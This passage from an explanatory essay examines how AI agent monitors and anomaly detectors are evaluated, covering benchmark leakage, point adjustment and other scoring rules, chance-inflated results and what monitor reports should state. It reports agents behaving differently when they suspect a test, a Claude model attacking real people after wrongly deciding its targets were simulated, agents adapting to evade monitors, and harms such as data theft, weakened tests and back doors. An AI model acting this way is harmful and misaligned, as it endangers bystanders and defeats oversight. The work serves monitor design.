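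TrajAD's performance on an unfamiliar kind of task does not rule out this explanation. A version trained without any of the simulated physical tasks reached an F1 of 83% on them, almost the same as the 84% of a version trained on every kind of task. The researchers take this as evidence that the detector learned general principles. But the same procedure produced the anomalies in all five areas, so a detector that had learned the procedure's traces would transfer just as well.

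The position of the errors was also easy to guess. In early experiments, models named the right step about 71.5% of the time, often without identifying what was wrong with it. The researchers then required models to describe the error as well, which makes guesses less likely to earn credit but leaves the errors in predictable places.

The labels look fairly good. People who checked 500 examples agreed with the labelled type of anomaly in 96% of cases and with its location in 94.5%. But the paper defines a trajectory as inefficient if any shorter one would achieve the same result, and it doesn't say whether anyone checked that the expert demonstrations were the shortest possible. Some "normal" trajectories may therefore be anomalous by that definition. Even a small share would matter when testing a monitor that needs a very low false-alarm rate, because if 1% of the normal trajectories were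 actually anomalous, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The paper also doesn't say whether both trajectories in a pair always went into the same part of the data. If the split ignored the pairs, about 90% of the anomalous test trajectories would have had their originals in the training set. The detector could then have matched a test trajectory to its original and flagged the differences.

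Finally, the paper reports no test on errors that agents made on their own, and none of its three categories requires the agent to do harm or hide anything. The main test of *Trajectory Guard* has the same limitation.

Logs of real incidents don't contain artificial errors, but their anomalies can still cluster at the end. If a reviewer stops an agent as soon as it uploads customer data, the log ends with the upload. A detector tested on such logs could score well by flagging the last action. This wouldn't help in deployment, because a monitor doesn't know which action will be last, and every harmless trajectory has a last action too.

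### Agents that suspect a test

Researchers can also give a real agent an opportunity to misbehave in a simulated environment and record what it does. This produces unscripted misconduct, but the agent may behave differently if it suspects a test, a fault that time-series data don't have.

Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used readings from inside Claude Mythos 5.2 to check for this. In 43% of audit transcripts, according to cheema, the model treated a situation as a test and let that shape a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

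Suppose an agent misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 95% of trials, it will misbehave in about 1.5% of them. If it then took all its deployed work to be real, a company that relied on the trials would underestimate its misconduct by a factor of about seven. The few harmful trajectories in the trials might also differ from those in deployment, so the detection rate measured for a monitor could be wrong too.

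But an agent could also behave worse if it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to use software tampering to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

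A developer therefore can't assume that tests always understate misconduct, and can't dismiss a harmful trajectory because the agent wrote that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. The behaviour also makes monitoring harder, because an agent's stated reason for an action may sound innocent and be wrong. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in its tests of models before release.

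An experiment could measure how suspicion of being tested affects an agent's behavior by keeping the task the same and randomly varying how realistic the surroundings look, for example by using either a believable company history or obvious placeholder names. Comparing trajectories with and without stated suspicion would be less reliable, because the most blatant temptations may also be the most suspicious. But if the agent is suspicious 95% of the time, 500 trials will include only about 25 in which it isn't. Even if it behaved well in all 25, its true rate of misconduct when unsuspecting could be as high as 11%. Trials that appear unsuspecting may also be misclassified, since an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it.

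## Faults in the way detectors are scored

Time-series anomalies often last for many observations, so researchers have to decide how much credit a detector earns for flagging only part of an anomaly. For years they usually used point adjustment, which counts every point in an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any one of them. Random alarms can outscore published detectors under this rule.

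### Point adjustment

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) traces the rule to Xu and colleagues, who reasoned that a single alert during an anomaly is enough for someone to act. If a server fails for eight hours, its operator does need only one alarm, not one a minute. But the rule then counts one lucky flag as hundreds of correct ones, while each false alarm still counts only once.

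Suppose a test set has a million points, of which 50,000 are anomalous, in 100 stretches of 500. A detector ignores the data and flags each point with a probability of 1%. On average it flags 500 anomalous points and 9,500 normal ones, so its precision is 5% and its detection rate is 1%. But the chance that it flags at least one point in a given stretch is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

Point adjustment therefore raises the number of correctly flagged points from 500 to about 49,700 and leaves the false alarms at 9,500.

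| Scoring rule | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 5% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Point adjustment | 84% | 99% | 0.91 |
| Adjusted detection rate, unadjusted precision | 5% | 99% | 0.10 |
| Each stretch counts once | 1% | 99% | 0.02 |

The third row calculates precision before the adjustment, as *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) suggests, to avoid the problem. The fourth treats each stretch as one event, so the detector gets 99 correct detections and 9,500 false alarms. Both methods still accept one alarm per anomaly as enough, but neither gives the detector a good score.

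The flaw gets worse as anomalies get longer. With anomalies of 10 points instead of 500, the same random flags would have an adjusted F1 of about 0.15. In the 10,000-agent company, this random flagging would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day and flag 63% of harmless trajectories.

### Random scores against published detectors

Kim and colleagues compared random anomaly scores with seven published neural-network detectors. They used five common datasets from a small water-treatment plant (SWaT), a model of a city's water supply (WADI), two NASA spacecraft (MSL and SMAP) and a set of servers (SMD). They also tried using the size of the input as the score, with no model.

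| Dataset | Random, adjusted F1 | Best of seven, adjusted F1 | Random, plain F1 | Input size, plain F1 | Best of seven, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.781 | 0.810 |
| WADI | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.353 | 0.570 |
| MSL | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.239 | 0.217 |
| SMAP | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.229 | 0.333 |
| SMD | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.494 | 0.529 |

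With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven detectors on four of the five datasets. The exception was SMD, where anomalies last only about 90 points on average. The adjusted scores also hid how poorly the detectors did on the spacecraft data. About 10.5% of the MSL test points are anomalous, so flagging every point gives an F1 of 0.19 without adjustment, and the best of the seven detectors reached only 0.217.

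The size of the input is a useful anomaly score because many anomalies in these datasets are sudden spikes. An untrained neural network did about as well because its output is close to zero for any input, so its score, the difference between input and output, is roughly the size of the input. A developer who compared a new detector only with other published ones would not notice that training had added so little.

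To fix this, Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, which credits the whole stretch only if the detector flags more than K% of its points. Setting K to 0 gives ordinary point adjustment, and setting it to 100 gives no adjustment. With K at 20 in the example above, a random detector would have to flag more than a fifth of all points to benefit, and its F1 could not get much above 0.3. On SWaT, F1 averaged over all values of K was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for random scores.

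PA%K suits a detector whose score should stay high throughout an anomaly, so it is a poor fit for an agent monitor that raises one alarm and stops the agent. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) proves that flagging any part of a previously missed anomaly always raises the PA%K score, but the increase can be tiny. If an agent would have copied files for 500 actions and the monitor flags only the first, the monitor gets credit for one action in 500, even though flagging that action could have prevented almost all the harm.

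### Position, earliness and distance

Other replacements for point adjustment differ in what they reward. Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, score each anomalous range as a whole, so a long anomaly counts no more than a short one. The recall for one range is

$$\alpha \times \text{existence} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{overlap}$$

Existence is 1 if the detector flagged any part of the range and 0 otherwise. Overlap is the share of the range that the detector flagged. The user can give some positions more weight and reduce the reward if the detector flagged the range in several pieces. Precision is calculated similarly, but averages over the detector's alarms instead of the true anomalies.

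Suppose an agent steals data in actions 41 to 60 and the monitor flags only actions 51 to 60. With equal weights, the overlap is 0.5. If the weights fall steadily from 20 for the first action to 1 for the last, it is 0.26. Tatbul and colleagues recommend weighting the beginning when a fast response matters, and the end when the response is irreversible and should wait for certainty. Pausing an agent is usually reversible, so an agent monitor would normally need more weight on the beginning.

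Averaging precision over alarms lets a detector score well while flagging almost the whole series. Huet, Navarro and Rossi (2022) showed this in *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms* with a detector that needs to find only one obvious anomaly. It flags every other point inside that anomaly, which produces many short, correct alarms, and then flags everything outside it as two very long alarms. With 50 short alarms, precision is at least 50/52, or 96%. On SWaT, this detector reached a range-based F1 of 0.99, while the best real detector they tested reached 0.46.

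Lavin and Ahmad (2015), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, designed the Numenta benchmark's score for live streams. A detector can't look ahead or be tuned by hand for each series. Only the first alarm in the window around each anomaly earns credit, which falls from nearly 1 at the start of the window to zero at the end. Alarms outside the window lose points.

In Lavin and Ahmad's worked example, one early detection adds 1.00 to the score and three false alarms together subtract 0.31. About nine false alarms cancel the credit for one detection. Users can and should change this ratio, which would be 50,000 to one at the earlier costs of $20 for a false alarm and $1 million for a miss. The reward for early detection is also weak. Tatbul and colleagues compared a detector that flagged the first part of each anomaly with one that flagged the last part, and their Numenta scores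 were 0.67 and 0.63. On Tatbul and colleagues' own F1 score, weighted towards the beginning of each anomaly, the two detectors scored 0.42 and 0.11.

Huet and colleagues proposed affiliation metrics, which give credit for alarms near an anomaly. These metrics divide the timeline into zones, each containing the moments nearest to one anomaly. An alarm's precision is the probability that a random moment in its zone is further from the anomaly than the alarm is. If the harmful action is number 50 of 100 and the monitor flags number 60, about 80% of actions are further away, so the precision is about 0.8. This can be reasonable, since a reviewer who opens the trajectory at action 60 may well notice what happened at action 50.

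Affiliation scores are easy to misread, though. If anomalies are short, flagging everything gives a precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. On SWaT, two standard detectors scored 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as flagging everything. The problem would be worse for a whole day's log from the 10,000-agent company, where a monitor that raised 100 false alarms at random times and missed the one harmful trajectory would still have an affiliation precision of about 0.5.

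### ROC and precision-recall areas

Researchers usually calculate all of these scores from alarms at a single threshold, which they often choose by looking at the test labels. Area scores avoid that choice by covering every threshold. A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, and a precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate. A perfect detector has an area of 1 under either curve. Random scores have a ROC area of about 0.5 and a precision-recall area close to the base rate.

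When harm is rare, a monitor can have a high ROC area but precision too low to be useful. Suppose monitor A's scores are normally distributed, with harmful trajectories scoring three standard deviations higher on average than harmless ones. Monitor B perfectly separates half of the harmful trajectories from the harmless ones and scores the other half no differently from harmless ones. The table shows how both would perform in the 10,000-agent company, where one trajectory in 100,000 is harmful.

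| Monitor | ROC area | Precision-recall area | False alarms a day when detecting half of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.04 | 135 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |

Monitor A has a much larger ROC area, but its precision would be only 0.4% at a detection rate of 50%. Most of the ROC curve covers false-alarm rates that the company could never accept. A rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms a day, yet it is a hundredth of the way along the horizontal axis.

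The area under the precision-recall curve depends on the base rate. If half the test trajectories were harmful, monitor A's area would be 0.98 instead of 0.04. An area measured on a test set full of attacks is therefore a poor guide to performance in deployment. The area under the ROC curve doesn't change with the base rate, but the company can't work out from it alone how many false alarms to expect.

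Boniol, Tsay and Elmore (2025), in *VUS*, extend both areas to anomalies whose boundaries are uncertain. Their score, the volume under the surface, adds a buffer before and after each anomaly and gives partial credit for alarms inside it. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026), which uses the precision-recall version as its main score, gives the formula as an average over buffer lengths from 0 to *W*:

$$\text{VUS-PR} = \frac{1}{W+1}\sum_{w=0}^{W} \text{AUC-PR}(w)$$

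VUS-ROC averages ROC areas in the same way. Averaging avoids the need to choose one buffer length, but the maximum length still affects the score. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that random scores had an average VUS-PR of 0.03 with no buffer and 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 points. With long buffers, alarms earn credit in much of the normal data around a short anomaly.

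Their alternative, AutoVUS, chooses a buffer for each anomaly and detector by how much it improves the score beyond what random alarms would get. This lowered the score for random alarms to 0.04. In one example, a detector that responded only near the true anomalies scored 0.61 under the usual version, while a noisier detector that also raised a false alarm scored 0.69. AutoVUS reversed the order, giving the first detector 0.61 and the noisier one 0.26. The evidence that AutoVUS ranks detectors better comes mostly from case studies by its designers.

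### The best of many runs

Most evidence that the replacement metrics are robust comes from the people who proposed them. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, July 2026) tested them independently. Lyu generated 41 sets of anomaly scores for each series, including pure noise, random walks and regularly spaced spikes, without using any information about where the anomalies were. Lyu called a metric "gameable" if, on at least a quarter of the series, these sets reached at least 90% of the result of the best of six real detectors.

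The table gives the results for the 250 series in the UCR archive.

| Score | One run | Best of 10 runs | Best of 41 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| ROC area | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Precision-recall area | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% |

In a single run, no replacement score was gameable on any of the six benchmarks Lyu tried, although one of them had only one series. If a researcher reported the best of several runs, affiliation F1 became gameable after three and the ROC scores after about ten. With all 41 runs, affiliation F1 was easier to game than point adjustment, which could be gamed with random scores on about 76% of series. The precision-recall scores stayed nearly flat on most benchmarks, but on Numenta's data VUS-PR reached 25% and range-based F1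 reached 35%. Hardly any score was gameable on the server data, because the real detectors did too well there for luck to match them.

ROC area can be high by chance because a short anomaly provides very little independent evidence. Suppose a test has one harmful trajectory among 10,000 and the monitor scores them all at random. The ROC area is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best of ten runs averages 0.91. The precision-recall area is one divided by the harmful trajectory's rank. Even in the best of ten runs, that rank is typically several hundred, so the area is about 0.001.

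Lyu's test inflates scores more than ordinary research practice does, because it picks the best run separately for each series. A researcher who picks one random seed for a whole benchmark benefits less, since good luck on some series cancels bad luck on others. The best of ten random runs would have an average ROC area of about 0.64 with ten independent harmful trajectories, and about 0.54 with 100. Picking the best run therefore inflates scores most for the kinds of harm with the fewest examples, which for agents are likely to include the most serious ones.

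The choice of score can also change which detector ranks first. Lyu found that the overall order of the six detectors was mostly the same across the replacement scores, but the best detector differed between scores on 84% of the series. A developer could therefore benefit from luck in another way, by trying several scores and reporting the most flattering one.

### Simple and complex detectors

Fairer scoring changed which methods looked best. *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared published deep-learning detectors with simple baselines. One baseline used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns in normal sensor readings, then measured how badly each new reading fitted them. Another used only the overall magnitude of the readings.

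| Method | Adjusted F1, SWaT | Plain F1, SWaT | Plain F1, WADI | Plain F1, SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| GDN, a graph neural network | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Magnitude of the readings | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| PCA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

With point adjustment, Anomaly Transformer was the best published method on SWaT. Without point adjustment, it scored slightly below a baseline that uses the magnitude of the readings as the anomaly score. PCA had the highest plain F1 on all three datasets and also did best on a range-based F1.

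Sarfraz and colleagues then trained a one-layer linear model to imitate the outputs of each of several neural networks. On SWaT, the imitation of GDN had an F1 of 0.808, compared with 0.810 for the original. On a smaller version of WADI, the imitation of GDN did slightly worse than the original, but the imitation of TranAD, another complex model, did better than its original, with an F1 of 0.572 compared with 0.511. A linear model could therefore capture nearly all of what helped these networks find anomalies.

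Every method in these comparisons used the threshold that gave its best F1 on the test data, so the scores are higher than a live detector would achieve. Sarfraz and colleagues also suggest that the datasets may partly limit the comparisons, because the methods tended to find the same anomalies and miss the same ones. If a test contains only very easy and very hard cases, a better method has little chance to score higher.

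Large networks had no significant advantage on TSB-AD either. More recently, Park and Kang report that PaAno, their small convolutional network, had the best results on TSB-AD for both single and multiple measurements, which suggests that learning can help without a large network. PaAno learns to give similar numbers to short segments that are close together in time. It then scores a new segment by how far its numbers are from those of the nearest normal segments, a final step as simple as many older methods.

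PaAno might do worse on a live stream because its score for each moment uses all the surrounding segments, including some that end after that moment. The monitor would have to wait for those later observations or do without them.

None of this shows that a simple detector is enough for AI agents. A language model can assess whether an agent had permission to delete a file, which PCA can't do, but a developer still needs to compare the language model with a simple baseline. If flagging trajectories by length catches most of the harmful ones in a test, a monitor's success on that test is weak evidence that it can recognize harm.

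### What a report on an agent monitor should state

A single summary score is not enough to choose a monitor. Suppose half the trajectories in a test are harmful. One monitor detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, while another detects 82% and wrongly flags 0.05%. Both have an F1 of 0.90. But in the 10,000-agent company, the first would raise 10,000 false alarms a day and the second would raise 50.

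The report should give the number of false alarms per day on real work, at the threshold the company will use. The developer should fix that threshold before the test. The report should also state how many trajectories the monitor read and whether several alarms on one trajectory count once or separately. If reviewers open a trajectory only once, five alarms on it take them little more work than one.

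Si, Li and colleagues (2024) built similar concerns into *TimeSeriesBench*, a benchmark for people who run large software systems. They argue that operators care about catching each anomaly at least once, avoiding false alarms, noticing long anomalies and responding early. In their example, a detector catches one anomaly and raises two false alarms. Point adjustment gives a precision of 80%, which is consistent with an anomaly of eight points, while counting the anomaly as one event gives 33%. They also propose a compromise that gives an anomaly of *k* points a weight of ln(*k* + *e*), which would make the precision about 54% for eight points. For agents, the length of an incident is a poor guide to its seriousness, since one upload can do more damage than 100 careless edits. It is therefore better to count incidents and report each kind separately.

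Si and colleagues measure delay by counting an anomaly as detected only if the alarm comes within a set number of observations after the anomaly starts. A report on an agent monitor could give the share of incidents detected within one action, within ten actions and by the end of the task. An average delay over detected incidents can mislead, as in the comparison of E-valuator with a single threshold. For irreversible harm, the report should state how often the alarm came before the action that caused it. If the agent may adapt to the monitor, the company also needs to know how much damage the agent can do without triggering an alarm.

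Detection rates should be separate for each type of harm, with the number of examples. These figures are invented:

| Type of harm | Detected | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened tests | 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 94% |
| Data theft | 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| Hidden back doors | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |
| Total | 193 of 240 | 80% | 75% to 85% |

The total looks good because most of the examples are weakened tests. It would tell a company worried about back doors almost nothing.

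The number of runs includes every prompt, model, threshold and random seed the developer tried on the test data. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts for a judging model, and each would detect 60% of data thefts in the long run. If their results on 20 thefts were independent, the best prompt would typically catch about 16, or 80%. In practice, the prompts would succeed and fail on many of the same thefts, so luck would raise the best score by less. The developer can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of incidents and reporting its results on another. If the monitor's verdicts vary between runs, the report should give the results of all the runs on that second set.

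Finally, the report should include simple baselines that raise the same number of alarms as the monitor. At 60 alarms a day, flagging trajectories at random would catch only 0.06% of harm, so almost any monitor will look impressive beside it. Better baselines flag the 60 longest trajectories, the 60 with the rarest pairs of tool calls, or the 60 that an inexpensive language model rates most suspicious, given a one-sentence instruction. If flagging the longest trajectories catches 11 of the 20 data thefts, catching 12 is not enough evidence that a monitor is worth the extra cost.
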